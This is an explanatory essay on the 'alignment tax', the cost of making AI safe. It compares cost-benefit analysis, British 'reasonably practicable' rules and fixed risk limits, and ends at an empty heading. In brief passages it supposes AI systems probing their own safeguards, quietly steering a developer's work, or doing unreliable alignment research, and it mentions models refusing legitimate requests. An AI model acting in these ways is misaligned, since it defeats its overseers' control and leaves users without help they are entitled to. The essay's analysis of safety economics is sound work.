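# When the Cost of Making AI Safe Is Too Large to Pay

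## What is an alignment tax, and in what senses can it be too large?

An alignment tax is the extra amount developers must spend or give up to build an artificial intelligence (AI) system that does what they intend, compared with building a similar system without that assurance. It can include money, computing power, researchers' time, delay, or worse performance on some tasks. Many writers call it a "safety tax". LessWrong, a forum that has long covered AI safety, warns in its entry on the term that the word "tax" can mislead readers into thinking only of money.

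That entry describes two extremes. With no tax, a safe system performs as well as an unsafe one, so nobody has a reason to deploy the unsafe one. With the maximum tax, making the system safe makes it useless, so people must choose between an unsafe system and no benefit from AI. The forum's contributors expect the actual tax to fall somewhere in between.

An alignment tax well below the maximum can still be too large in three senses. It may exceed the harm it prevents. It may exceed the value of the AI, in which case people would do better not to build the system. Or it may be worthwhile but more than the people who would have to bear it can manage. These problems have different remedies, and a little algebra is enough to distinguish them.

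### What the tax pays for

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, gives the word "alignment" a narrow meaning. In *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018), he calls an AI aligned with an operator when it is trying to do what the operator wants. The definition concerns the AI's motives, not its competence. If an AI assistant buys apples because it believes its operator likes them, when the operator in fact prefers oranges, the assistant is mistaken but still aligned. Better knowledge would make it a better assistant without making it more aligned. Christiano also excludes measures that only contain a system whose preferences differ from its operator's, such as keeping it in a very secure box. He concedes that the definition is imprecise, since nobody has settled what "trying" means for a machine or how to establish what a person wants.

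People who write about the alignment tax usually count more than this. *Pop Culture Alignment Research and Taxes* defines it as the additional cost of making a system safe, which includes tests before deployment and design work that steers a system away from bad failures. The secure box and the testing that catches honest errors also count under that definition. The wide sense is the useful one for asking whether safety costs too much, because a catastrophe does the same damage whether bad motives or a blunder caused it.

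*Pop Culture Alignment Research and Taxes* credits the idea to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, and its popularity to Christiano. Yudkowsky thought of the tax as extra development time. In *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time*, Yudkowsky (2017) imagines two projects working towards advanced AI with the same ideas and similar computing resources. One cuts every possible corner, while the other hurries where it can but takes enough care to keep its chance of success above 25%. He claims the careful project will normally take longer than the careless one by at least 50% or two years, whichever is less.

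Yudkowsky supports the 50% figure mostly by analogy. He says that NASA has written almost bug-free code for some projects at 100 times the usual cost per line, that most of a rocket's cost goes toward keeping it from exploding, and that surgeons take longer over people than they would over large plants if killing one in ten were acceptable. Separately, he argues that engineers who only partly understand a system cannot tell in advance which component will fail, as with the O-ring seals on the Space Shuttle, so they have to over-engineer all of it. The analogies make the figure unsurprising, but they are not measurements, and he offers them only "to the best of my knowledge". He also sets a low threshold for care. A project that fails almost three times in four still qualifies, so the extra time in his comparison provides only a chance of safety.

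### Paying the tax and reducing it

Christiano distinguished two responses to an alignment tax: paying it and reducing it. The EA Forum, a discussion site for people in the effective altruism movement, traces this distinction to a talk he gave in April 2020.

To pay the alignment tax, a company or government has to be willing to accept the extra cost and hold a system back until it is aligned. Advocates can try to persuade such actors one at a time, or they can help a group of them coordinate so that all pay together. Researchers can reduce the tax by speeding up work on algorithms that developers can align at little extra cost, ahead of those they cannot, or by making existing algorithms easier to align. They aim for an aligned version of each algorithm at an extra cost low enough that developers would choose to bear it.

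In *Desiderata for AI alignment*, Christiano sets a strict standard for how small the alignment tax should be. He points out that developers can always avoid unsafe AI by making a spreadsheet instead, so the question is how much they must give up to do so. He would count a method as a success if the share of resources that goes to alignment falls towards zero as AI systems become more powerful. He distrusts looser targets because researchers find it very hard to tell how far behind an uncompetitive method will fall, and may be tempted to guess that the gap will be tolerable. They can judge fairly easily whether a method is plausibly competitive with the best unsafe one.

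Reducing the alignment tax also makes society more likely to pay it. Christiano expects society to be able and willing to accept some loss of efficiency, but a larger loss makes the coordination problem harder. Developers of safety methods still reason this way. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) proposes adding synthetic text to the data on which a model already trains, and argues that safety techniques stand a better chance of adoption when they are simple to implement and reduce general capability only slightly. The proposed method needs no new algorithm, which is a large part of its appeal.

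### Performance, development and time

Jan Leike, who worked on OpenAI's early instruction-following model InstructGPT, divides alignment taxes into performance taxes, development taxes and time-to-deployment taxes. His post *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* was circulating on LessWrong by January 2023.

A performance tax is a loss of ability in the finished system. Machine-learning papers often use "alignment tax" to mean only this. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a model's score on a set of general tests before safety training minus its score on the same tests afterwards. The paper attributes part of the loss to safety training adjusting some of the same internal parameters that support general skills, so its method removes the part of each adjustment that would interfere with those skills.

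A drop in test scores is hard to compare with money, so Leike instead measures the tax as the percentage of extra computation the aligned model needs, when it answers, to match the unaligned model's score. A model that must always produce two answers and keep the better one does twice the work, which is a tax of 100%. Leike's other example is a model that needs the best of four answers on a tenth of its tasks, which he counts as a tax of 40%. By the method he used for two answers, the extra work is three answers on a tenth of the tasks, or 30%. The discrepancy is small, but it shows that such percentages depend on the chosen baseline.

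Alignment can also improve performance, which makes the performance tax negative. Leike reports that people preferred answers from a small InstructGPT model to those from a GPT-3 base model more than a hundred times its size, because base models are not trained to help users. He adds that this comparison leaves out content restrictions, and a model that refuses legitimate requests is less useful to its users.

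Whether safety training must always reduce performance is therefore an open question, but some definitions assume that it must. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) treats "safety tax" and "alignment tax" as synonyms and defines them to mean that such training "will inevitably sacrifice" general performance. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), another survey, reviews several kinds of evidence on the trade-off and recommends measuring safety and usefulness together, without assuming that a loss is unavoidable. The second approach is better because it leaves open the possibility that the tax is zero.

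Development taxes are the effort and expense of alignment work, including researchers' time, computation, and pay for the people who rate a model's answers. Leike's rough guess for InstructGPT was 5–20% of GPT-3's development cost. He says most of this cost does not grow with the size of the model, so it is a smaller share of the total for a large model than for a small one.

A time-to-deployment tax is the time that alignment work adds before a model can be released. Leike lists seven steps between a raw model and an aligned product, from collecting prompts to final evaluation by people, and most of them need some repetition. A company can shorten the process by reusing its data and code, as OpenAI did, but Leike warns that at some point more capable models will need different techniques, so the time saved will not last. An industry can also choose to delay. Social Europe's *Narrow Metrics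 Teach AI Agents to Cheat, Hack, and Flatter* reports that in 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies joined calls to "pace" the frontier, meaning to advance more slowly and with more attention to safeguards.

Kokotajlo (2020) had already made much the same division in *Three kinds of competitiveness*, where he asks whether a safe system can match its rivals in performance, cost and date of arrival. Which matters most depends on the kind of competition. If the first very capable system gives its owner control of the future, a project whose system is twice as capable and half the price still loses if it arrives 100 days late. If advanced AI spreads through the economy over decades, a 100-day delay hardly matters, and price and performance decide the outcome.

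An alignment tax can be a very large percentage and still be a small cost. Leike considers using AI systems to do alignment research for the next generation of AI. Suppose the computation for this work would cost 1% as much as developing the new system, and making the AI systems that do it trustworthy imposes a tax of 1,000%. The cost of the research would then rise from 1% to 11% of the development cost, which a developer might well accept. Whether a tax is too large depends less on the percentage than on how the total cost compares with its benefits and the developer's resources.

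### Who pays

Society as a whole can bear the alignment tax, through public spending, through regulation that raises prices, or by waiting longer for the benefits of AI. Platypus Economics' *How Much Would You Pay to Prevent the AI Apocalypse?* uses the analogy of airbags, which add several hundred dollars to the price of every new car in America and lower the chance of death. Spending on AI safety buys a similar reduction in risk for a whole population.

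A developer spends money, computation and time on making AI safe, and can also lose customers if its product becomes worse or more expensive than its competitors'. Individuals can bear an alignment tax too, though in a looser sense, since few of them build advanced AI. *How should we split focus between aligning AI vs. slowing it down?* (Herd and cousin_it, 2026) discusses people who want to reduce the risk and have only their own money and effort to put into alignment research or into slowing AI down. Such a person gives up money or some years of work. The same total tax can be trivial for a society, ruinous for a company and far more than any individual could bear.

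### Comparing the tax with the alternatives

A simple model makes "too large" precise. Take V as the value of AI that works, measured against not building it, and L as the loss in a catastrophe. The probability of catastrophe is p₀ without the safety work and p₁ with it, where p₁ is smaller. T is the tax. B is the safety budget, the most that the payer can or will give up. All the values have to be in one unit, which for lost performance or delay means a conversion like Leike's. The payer has three options, with these expected values:

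- build with the safety work: (1 − p₁)V − p₁L − T
- build without it: (1 − p₀)V − p₀L
- not building: 0

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a formal study of the race towards artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can do), similarly sets a value V against ruin. It describes safety testing in ordinary research and development as a fixed cost or a temporary delay before a product goes on sale. Safety work on this kind of AI helps determine whether the product is worth V or brings ruin, so it belongs in the calculation of the product's value.

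Paying the tax beats building unsafely when the expected value of building with the safety work is at least that of building without it. The terms rearrange to

T ≤ (p₀ − p₁)(V + L).

The right-hand side is the expected benefit of the safety work. With probability p₀ − p₁, the work turns a catastrophe into a success, and the world gains V and avoids L.

Paying beats not building when the safer system has a positive expected value after the tax:

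T ≤ (1 − p₁)V − p₁L.

A tax is worth paying when it meets both conditions. It is affordable when

T ≤ B.

Some invented numbers show how the conditions interact. Suppose V is 100 and L is 1,000, so that a catastrophe would destroy ten times what success would create, and safety work cuts the probability of catastrophe from p₀ = 0.2 to p₁ = 0.02. Building safely is then better than building unsafely if the tax is below 0.18 × 1,100 = 198, and better than not building at all if the tax is below 0.98 × 100 − 0.02 × 1,000 = 78.

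Building safely is therefore the best option when the tax is below 78. Between 78 and 198, not building is best, though building safely is still better than building unsafely. Above 198, building unsafely is better than building safely, but its expected value of −120 is still far worse than that of not building. A developer who never considers leaving the system unbuilt will conclude that a tax of 150 is worth paying, because building safely is still better than building unsafely. The example is artificial, but people can easily make the same mistake when they treat the arrival of the technology as settled.

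Now suppose that the unsafe system is less dangerous, with p₀ = 0.05, and everything else stays the same. The tax above which building unsafely is better than building safely falls to 0.03 × 1,100 = 33. This is now the binding limit, because building unsafely has an expected value of 45 and is therefore better than not building.

| p₀ | Tax | Build with safety work | Build unsafely | Not building | Best option |
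|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 30 | 48 | −120 | 0 | pay the tax |
| 0.2 | 100 | −22 | −120 | 0 | not building |
| 0.2 | 250 | −172 | −120 | 0 | not building |
| 0.05 | 30 | 48 | 45 | 0 | pay the tax |
| 0.05 | 100 | −22 | 45 | 0 | build unsafely |

Building unsafely is worth nothing when the danger without safety work, p₀, equals V/(V + L), which with these stakes is one in eleven, or about 9%. The binding limit on the tax changes at this point. If the danger is higher, the payer should compare the tax with not building, and if it is lower, with building unsafely.

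A tax greater than V is always too large, because not building avoids the catastrophe and gives up only V. A larger L strengthens the case against building unsafely but doesn't raise this limit. If the risk that remains after the safety work is above one in eleven, building is a mistake even when the tax is zero. Yudkowsky's careful project could far exceed that risk, since a project that barely met his 25% threshold would have a p₁ of almost 0.75 if each of its failures were a catastrophe.

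The model simplifies in several ways. It weighs outcomes by their expected value, so it ignores any special aversion to risking everything. It treats the safety work as all or nothing, when a developer can often do part of it. It also sets the value of not building at zero, which is right only if nobody else builds. If a rival goes ahead, a developer that stays out gives up V without removing the danger. Industry insiders told Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, that the race between companies and countries may be impossible to reconcile with safety.

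### Worth paying and still unaffordable

If the payer has a safety budget of B = 20 and the tax is 30, the tax is worth paying at either value of p₀, but the payer can't afford it. The loss from this shortfall of 10 depends on the next-best option. When p₀ is 0.05, the payer falls back on building unsafely and loses only 3 in expected value, getting 45 instead of 48. When p₀ is 0.2, the sensible fallback is not building, and the loss is the full 48. A partial purchase may reduce this loss. If spending 20 lowered the probability of catastrophe from 0.2 to 0.05, the result would be worth 45 − 20 = 25, which is worse than the full package but better than not building.

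Something can be worth its price and still be unaffordable, a problem health economists often meet. *When cost-effective interventions are unaffordable* (Bilinski, Neumann and colleagues, 2017) contrasts two ways of judging a medical programme. Cost-effectiveness analysis finds the cost of each unit of health gained and compares it with a threshold, the most that society is assumed to be willing to pay for that unit. Budget impact analysis adds up what the payer would have to spend over the next one to five years. New drugs for hepatitis C were cost-effective in many settings even at high prices, yet health systems could not afford to give them to everyone who might benefit. By one estimate, treating all patients would have cost the equivalent of 10% of all pharmaceutical spending in several countries.

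In theory, the two judgements should agree. A planner with a fixed budget would rank every programme by cost-effectiveness and buy down the list until the money ran out, and the threshold would be the cost-effectiveness ratio of the last programme it bought. Researchers usually take the threshold from outside instead, commonly one to three times a country's output per head for each year of healthy life, and many health budgets are too small to buy everything that passes. The problem is not rare. Of 384 studies that Bilinski and colleagues examined, 12 included a formal budget analysis and another 37 discussed budgets informally. More than half of these 49 concluded that cost-effective programmes might be unaffordable.

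Timing is one cause. A vaccination programme against human papillomavirus must be paid for at the start, while most of its benefits come decades later. The paper's stylised version costs about $8.25 million over five years, in countries whose governments might spend $9 million a year on all routine immunisation. An AI developer likewise has to find T this year, while the saving from avoiding a catastrophe comes later, and it cannot easily borrow against a disaster that will not happen.

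The other cause is that costs and benefits fall on different people. Cost-effectiveness studies often count gains to the whole of society, whereas a budget analysis counts only what the payer spends. Suppose, in the example with p₀ = 0.2, that a developer would capture 20 of the 100 units of value and suffer 50 of the 1,000 units of loss. For the developer, paying the tax is better than building unsafely only up to a tax of 0.18 × 70 = 12.6. It would therefore not be worth the developer's while to pay a tax of 30, even though the tax is well worth paying for society. More funds would not change the developer's decision, but a rule that made it liable for the rest of the loss might.

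When something is called "unaffordable", the money for it usually exists. *The ethics of aggregation in cost-effectiveness analysis* disputes the simple view that a health system without the resources cannot buy, and compares the planner's task to filling a shelf from a large pile of books. Once the shelf is full, a new book fits only if the owner is willing to remove another. A safety budget similarly depends on will as well as means, and a government or a company can enlarge it by giving up something else.

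Leike applies a similar test to all of humanity. Suppose that a fixed amount of research would solve the alignment problem for good, at a total cost of X dollars, and that humanity could raise Y dollars before it was too late. Humanity then needs Y to be greater than X. He argues that even a tax of ten or a hundred times might be acceptable, unless the cost before tax is already close to Y. This is the condition T ≤ B with a deadline. It assumes that the solution is worth the price, which is reasonable for a permanent solution but much less so for safety work that leaves a substantial risk.

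Christiano's first response is to raise B through persuasion, subsidy and coordination. This helps when the tax is worth paying but exceeds the payer's budget, as with a tax of 30 and a budget of 20. It does not help when p₀ is 0.2 and the tax is 100, because even a payer with unlimited funds should not build that system. His second response, research that lowers T, helps in both cases. It can bring a tax within the budget, and it can make a system worth building that nobody should have built before, however large the budget, provided that some finite payment would make the system safe.

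## How safe is good enough?

Even a well-funded developer has to decide when to stop spending on safety, because few measures remove a danger completely. Developers can usually add safety in steps, such as another month of testing or a stricter filter on a model's answers. Each step reduces the remaining risk, but later steps usually reduce it by less for the same money. Safety is good enough when a stated rule permits the developer to stop adding measures and go ahead.

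Three such rules can give different answers about the same measure. Under cost-benefit analysis, the developer buys each measure that costs no more than the harm it averts, and stops when the next one would cost more. If a measure costs c and lowers the probability of a harm H by Δp, the condition for buying it is

c ≤ Δp × H.

This applies the earlier comparison between building safely and unsafely to one piece of safety work at a time, with H standing for V + L.

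Under a fixed risk limit, a regulator sets the highest risk that anyone may impose on other people. An activity above the limit has to stop, however large its benefits and however much it would cost to make safer, while one below the limit may go ahead with no further spending on safety.

The remaining rule comes from British law, which requires employers to keep risks "as low as reasonably practicable". An employer must take a safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit, so a measure that costs somewhat more than the harm it prevents is still required.

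### Gross disproportion

The test of gross disproportion goes back to *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 Court of Appeal case about whether it was reasonably practicable to secure the roof and sides of a road in a mine. Lord Justice Asquith held that the owner must weigh the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, "whether in money, time or trouble", and is excused only by showing that the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk. Lord Justice Tucker added that cost should count for less as the risk grows.

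Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), bases its guidance on these two passages. This legal basis is rather narrow. SHP's *Legislation and proportionality reckoning with risk*, an article in the safety trade press, notes that Edwards was a personal-injury claim, not a criminal case, and predates the 1974 Act that now imposes these duties on employers. HSE acknowledges that the courts have given little guidance on the phrase. Its view that the permitted disproportion should rise with the risk is its own interpretation, and no authoritative case has settled the question.

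HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* expresses gross disproportion as a number. An employer divides the cost of a measure by its benefit and may refuse the measure only if the result exceeds a "disproportion factor". The factor starts a little above 1 and rises with the severity and frequency of the harm. HSE has no formula for it, so employers and inspectors must argue for a value in each case.

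Under this rule, HSE ignores a company's size and finances, because otherwise a struggling firm could lawfully run greater risks than a rich competitor. A company may therefore be required to take a measure it can't afford, in which case it has to give up the activity.

The employer may count delay as a cost, but not always at its full value. If a company shuts down an oil platform to make it safer, it can sell the oil later, so HSE lets it count little more than the interest on the postponed income. By the same reasoning, an AI developer that releases a product six months late has not lost six months of revenue unless customers go elsewhere in the meantime.

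### Limits for workers and the public

British regulators combine this rule with fixed limits. In 1986 Sir Frank Layfield's report on the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station recommended that HSE publish guidelines on tolerable levels of risk to workers and the public. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* sets out the resulting framework, which divides risks into three regions. The highest risks are unacceptable whatever their benefits, apart from exceptional cases. The lowest are broadly acceptable, and inspectors seldom ask for further action to reduce them. People will tolerate the risks in between for the sake of some benefit, provided that whoever creates them keeps them as low as reasonably practicable.

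The top region begins at a 1 in 1,000 chance of death each year for a worker, and at 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public who has the risk imposed on them. The bottom region lies below 1 in a million a year for both. An industrial site is also intolerable if the chance of a single accident killing 50 or more people is above 1 in 5,000 a year.

HSE says the individual limits "rarely bite". In 1999/2000 the death rate in construction was about 1 in 21,000, far below the limit for workers. The limits rule out extreme cases, but in most cases the duty to do what is reasonably practicable determines how much safety is required.

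### One measure under the three rules

Suppose a measure costs £3 million and averts harm valued at £1 million, for example by cutting the chance of a £1 billion accident by 1 in 1,000. The measure fails a cost-benefit test because each pound spent averts only 33 pence of harm.

With a disproportion factor of 10, the company must buy the measure, because it costs only three times its benefit. The company would have to buy it at any price up to £10 million. With a factor of 2, it could refuse. The decision therefore depends on the factor chosen, and HSE suggests only that a factor above 10 is unlikely even for an explosion that could kill 20 people.

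The higher factor of 10 also makes the decision less sensitive to error. HSE warns that the inputs to such calculations can be uncertain by a factor of three or more. If the harm averted could be anywhere from £333,000 to £3 million, a £3 million measure costs between one and nine times its benefit. Under cost-benefit analysis, the measure breaks even only if it averts the full £3 million of harm, but a factor of 10 makes it compulsory across the whole range.

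The £3 million and £1 million figures don't help the regulator apply a fixed limit. The regulator needs to know who bears the risk and how large it is each year, with and without the measure. Suppose the risk falls on a family living beside the plant, for whom the limit is 1 in 10,000. If the measure cuts their annual risk of death from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 20,000, the company must adopt it or close the plant. If their risk is already 1 in 20,000, the limit does not require the company to act. If the measure only cuts their risk from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000, the company must find a better one or close the plant. The price and the total harm averted could be the same in all three cases if the number of people exposed differed.

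### The 37 percent bound

Cost-benefit analysis sometimes also limits total spending. In *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, Gordon and Loeb (2002) found that a company protecting a set of data should often spend no more than about 37% of the loss it expects without further protection.

Assume for simplicity that an attack is certain to come. It succeeds with probability v if the company spends nothing more, and a success costs the company L, so the expected loss is vL. Spending z lowers the probability of a breach to S(z, v). The net benefit is

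[v − S(z, v)]L − z,

and it is greatest when one more pound of spending would reduce the expected loss by exactly one pound.

The 37% figure is easiest to derive if each extra pound removes the same percentage of the remaining risk. Then S = ve^(−kz), where k measures how productive the spending is, and the best amount to spend is z* = ln(kvL)/k. As a share of the expected loss, this is ln(x)/x, where x = kvL. The share peaks at 1/e, or 36.8%, when x equals e (about 2.72). It is smaller when security spending is very productive, because a little is enough, and when spending is very unproductive, because little of it is worth buying.

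Gordon and Loeb proved the bound for two other families of formulas. In one of their examples, a breach would cost $400,000 and is certain unless the company acts. The best amount to spend is $100,000, or 25% of the expected loss, which only halves the chance of a breach. Beyond that, each extra dollar would save less than a dollar. In their second family, very vulnerable data is extremely expensive to protect, and a company with the same potential loss should spend nothing once the chance of a breach exceeds about 70%. That advice makes sense for a customer list that will probably leak anyway, but it doesn't account for the option of not building a dangerous AI system.

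The proof assumes that spending reduces risk from the first dollar, with steadily diminishing returns and no fixed costs. It also assumes that the company is indifferent between a gamble and its average outcome, and that attackers do not react to its defences. The absence of fixed costs matters a lot. If the only available measure costs 90, eliminates an expected loss of 100 and does nothing when half finished, the company should spend 90. Some AI safety work may be like this, since a half-built method for detecting deception may detect none.

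The 37% bound can fail even without fixed costs. In *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, Willemson constructed formulas that meet all the original conditions yet justify spending close to 50% of the expected loss. If one technical condition on smoothness is relaxed, the share can approach 100%. His formulas describe risks that a finite sum can almost or entirely remove. When returns barely diminish, a company that should spend anything should keep spending until the risk is almost gone. *Investing in Cybersecurity*, a later account of the model, reports that mathematicians have extended the bound to a large range of formulas, but accepts Willemson's exceptions.

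The rule is even less reliable against intelligent opponents. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) models an attacker who also chooses how much to invest, and the defender's best choice may be to spend as much as the entire potential loss. An AI system that looked for gaps in its own safeguards would be more like this attacker than like the fixed threat in the original model.

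Some writers on AI nevertheless apply the rule without these qualifications. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, advise organisations to spend no more than a third of the expected harm on controlling AI agents, and call anything above that "over-insuring". Their model of these agents depends on the harm per unreviewed action, which they say nobody has estimated. Gordon and Loeb, by contrast, excluded catastrophic losses and the protection of national and public assets from their model, because people facing an immense loss will pay more than its average value to avoid it.

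### An irreversible catastrophe of unknown probability

Suppose a catastrophe costs 1,100 in total, as before, and a safety measure costs 30. Nobody has observed such a catastrophe, so estimates of how much the measure reduces its probability may differ by a factor of a hundred.

| Reduction in probability | Harm averted | Cost ÷ harm averted | Cost-benefit analysis | Disproportion factor of 10 |
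|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 110 | 0.27 | buy | buy |
| 1 in 100 | 11 | 2.7 | reject | buy |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.1 | 27 | reject | reject |

Under cost-benefit analysis, the decision depends almost entirely on a guess about the harm averted. A factor of 10 in favour of safety protects against a tenfold underestimate of that harm, but the estimates here differ by more than a factor of 10. HSE claims only that its bias towards safety makes up "to some extent" for imprecise figures, and notes that uncertainty is usually greatest for rare events with severe consequences.

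Irreversibility is a separate difficulty. A company that runs hundreds of plants can reasonably rely on averages, because good years offset bad ones and it learns from its accidents. No later years can offset a catastrophe that ends society, and nobody can learn from it. A disproportion factor allows for this crudely, by making people pay more to prevent harm than the expected harm itself. HSE justifies part of the extra weight by saying that society minds one accident that kills ten people more than ten accidents that kill one person each, but it has no factor for an accident that ends society.

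The reasonably practicable test has another weakness. Someone who applied only this test could do the safety work and then build a system that would be better left unbuilt, like the earlier developer who never considered not building. HSE accepts that when a business could not exist without a particular design, inspectors can use the test to ask how to make that design safer, but not to forbid the business. Stopping such a project requires a limit on the remaining risk or a comparison that includes not building.

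Under a fixed limit on risk, someone has to show that the risk is below the limit. A statistical rule of thumb is that after n independent trials without a failure, we can be about 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/n. To demonstrate an annual risk of catastrophe below 1 in 10,000, a developer would therefore need about 30,000 years of comparable operation without one. Running many copies of a system at once would not supply those years, because the copies share the same flaws. Evidence from one model also may not apply to the next, because the models differ.

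Choosing the number is no easier. Suppose a regulator started from HSE's criterion of 50 deaths at 1 in 5,000 a year and halved the permitted frequency each time the possible death toll doubled. For an event that killed eight billion people, the limit would be about 1 in 800 billion a year. No test could confirm that an AI system met it. HSE also warns that its criterion applies directly only to major industrial installations and may not be valid even for a burst dam. Any limit designed for AI, such as the proposed ceiling on monthly risk, would be just as hard to test.

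A limit still has a practical advantage, because it can put the burden of proof on the developer. A cost-benefit analysis can easily leave out a danger that nobody can quantify. If a developer must first show that the risk is tolerable, ignorance counts against going ahead. British regulators have taken this approach to a few hazards that they doubted could be controlled. Regulations of 1967 banned the manufacture and use of 2-naphthylamine, a potent carcinogen, because exposure was very difficult to control and the possible harm was severe. HSE adds that society may refuse a hazard whose consequences are too extreme "however small the likelihood". Taken literally, that would rule out any technology with a conceivable route to disaster, so regulators would still need to judge which routes are credible.

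Cost-benefit analysis is the weakest rule to use alone for a catastrophe of this kind. It is better to require a positive case that the risk is below a limit, and then to require every further safety measure whose cost is not grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. The case would rest on judgement as well as measurement, but other people could at least examine it.

### What AI developers accept

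AI developers mostly describe acceptable risk in words. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before the company deploys a highly capable model. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage, but does not say how improbable it must be. In the versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy in force during 2025, Anthropic promised to keep risks below "acceptable levels". When Google DeepMind announced changes to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025, it wrote of reducing risks to "manageable levels".

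Risk reports, in which a company assesses a particular model, come closer to an estimate. In a pilot report of October 2025, Anthropic assessed the risk that its model Claude Opus 4 would contribute to a catastrophe through its own misaligned actions, and judged it "very low, but not completely negligible". Anthropic reached much the same conclusion in its 2026 sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6.

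Such a phrase could mean one in 1,000 or one in a million. With the stakes used above, a one in 1,000 risk has an expected cost of 1.1, so a measure that cost 1 and removed the risk would pass even a cost-benefit test. At one in a million, the same measure would cost about 900 times the harm it averted and would fail under any factor HSE is likely to accept. A risk that is not negligible would also probably fall in HSE's middle region, where the company would have to justify declining each further measure. It could not do so by pointing to its competitors, since HSE warns that even a universal practice in an industry may not be good practice.

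xAI has published a number. Its Risk Management Framework of August 2025 made it a condition of deployment that a model answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries. That is a limit on behaviour in a test, and converting it into a risk of harm would require knowing how many people make dangerous requests, how much the answers help them and what they could then do. If people made 10,000 such requests, a model just inside the limit might answer about 500 of them, and one usable answer about a biological weapon could do more damage than the other 499 together.

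## How large is the cost, and how does it change as AI becomes more capable?

A developer that has chosen a safety standard still has to find out what it costs to meet, and that cost changes as its systems become more capable. Some people talk about solving the alignment problem, after which the spending could stop, while others talk about a tax that takes a steady share of resources forever. *Safety tax functions* (Cotton-Barratt, 2024) reconciles these seemingly conflicting descriptions by letting the alignment tax vary with the capability of the technology.

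### Required safety plotted against capability

As a dangerous technology becomes more capable, the level of safety needed to avert the danger may level off or keep rising, depending on the kind of problem. Some problems have a lasting solution, so the level needed rises until somebody finds it and then stays flat. For example, builders who learned to use fire-resistant materials could go on using them in much larger buildings than they first had in mind. In computer security, the level needed keeps rising because each advance in the underlying technology opens new routes for attack.

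Most real problems have a part that can be solved outright and a part that keeps using resources. Error-correcting codes solved the problem of sending messages over a noisy line, but they still take up a little of the line's capacity. Even in computer security, a particular hole often has a clean fix.

Cotton-Barratt then measures the resources that C and S require in the same unit, either dollars or months of researchers' time, so that the alignment tax is the ratio S/C. If S stops growing, the tax falls towards zero as C grows, as Christiano's strict standard requires. If S grows in proportion to C, the tax is constant. If S grows faster than C, the tax keeps rising.

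His final graph plots the tax itself against capability. A horizontal line at 10% represents a policy of always spending a tenth as much on safety as on capability. The policy keeps the technology safe wherever the curve is below that line.

He expects the curve to start low, since a weak technology can do little harm. It should eventually level off, because a mature technology has no general discoveries left to make and needs only routine safeguards. In between, developers have to pay for safety research as well as safeguards, so the curve usually has a peak. He allows for several peaks, or for none above the long-run level if the safety research finishes early.

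Whether people can afford the safety tax probably depends most on how high it peaks. If it never exceeds 0.1%, they should manage fairly easily, but paying a tax that peaks at a thousand times the spending on capability would take extraordinary coordination. The length of the peak also matters, because people may accept a large sacrifice if they only have to make it once. The long-run level matters because competition has plenty of time to reduce spending on safety.

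A sudden rise in the required tax is also hard to pay for, because C and S are running totals. Suppose a developer has spent 100 on capability and 5 on safety, which is enough while the required tax is 5%. The next step in capability costs 10 more and raises the required tax to 20%. Total safety spending must now reach 22, so the developer must spend another 17 on safety alongside the 10 on capability. The tax for that step alone is 170%, although the required tax on total capability spending never exceeds 20%. A developer with a safety budget of 5 a year would have to hold the system back for more than three years.

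Drawing a single curve assumes a sharp line between safe and unsafe. To allow for degrees of risk, Cotton-Barratt draws several contours, each showing the tax needed to keep the risk at a particular level. Suppose a tax of 10% keeps the chance of catastrophe to 1 in 100. If a tax of 12% would reduce it to 1 in 10,000, the contours are close together, and a strict standard requires only a slightly higher tax than a lax one. If the same reduction requires a tax of 1,000%, whether safety is affordable depends on the standard chosen.

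Contours tend to be close together when engineers understand a problem well and can add safety mostly through spare parts and backups. Cotton-Barratt suspects the contours are far apart for AI, because we may have little idea how hard the problem is.

### Where the peak may lie for AI

*AI safety tax dynamics* (2024), a follow-up by Cotton-Barratt, points out that progress in AI might change society's ability to make it safe, which is not true of most technologies. Better solar panels do not help anyone do research or negotiate treaties, but better AI might help with both. Cotton-Barratt expects AI eventually to do most of the research on capability and on safety. The required tax rises if AI becomes good at capability research first and falls if it becomes good at safety research first. AI might also help companies and countries agree to pay a high tax, if the help arrives before the tax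 peaks.

He thinks the cost of making AI safe peaks when AI is mildly to moderately superintelligent, meaning better than people at research and strategic planning but not far beyond them. In his view, systems about as capable as people have few ways to cause human extinction or anything comparable. They would struggle to build up power or to run a secret laboratory with enough computers, and a watchful company could probably catch a system that was quietly steering the company's work. By the time AI is far beyond human ability, moderately superintelligent systems will probably have worked out much of the theory of aligning it.

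Between those two stages, automation is likely to be uneven, and capability research could advance faster than safety research. Developers can score a system's capability more easily than its safety, which makes capability research easier to automate. Good safety work may also need a kind of philosophical judgement that capability research does not.

Will Aldred, a commenter on the EA Forum, doubted that this judgement would develop on its own. He gave a 30 or 40% chance that a superintelligence would have enough of it to avoid an existential catastrophe, even if its developers had succeeded in making it try to do what they want. Cotton-Barratt replied that his own argument depends only on a weaker skill, the ability to reason well about questions that have factual answers nobody can yet test. He thinks one such question is whether a proposed AI would do something terrible.

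Cotton-Barratt says he is "not super confident" about any of this. The predicted fall after the peak seems the weaker half of the argument, because it relies on moderately superintelligent systems to do honest alignment research in the period when he thinks they are most dangerous. If their research is unreliable, the tax could stay high long after he expects it to fall. All measurements so far come from well before the peak.

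### Performance lost in safety training

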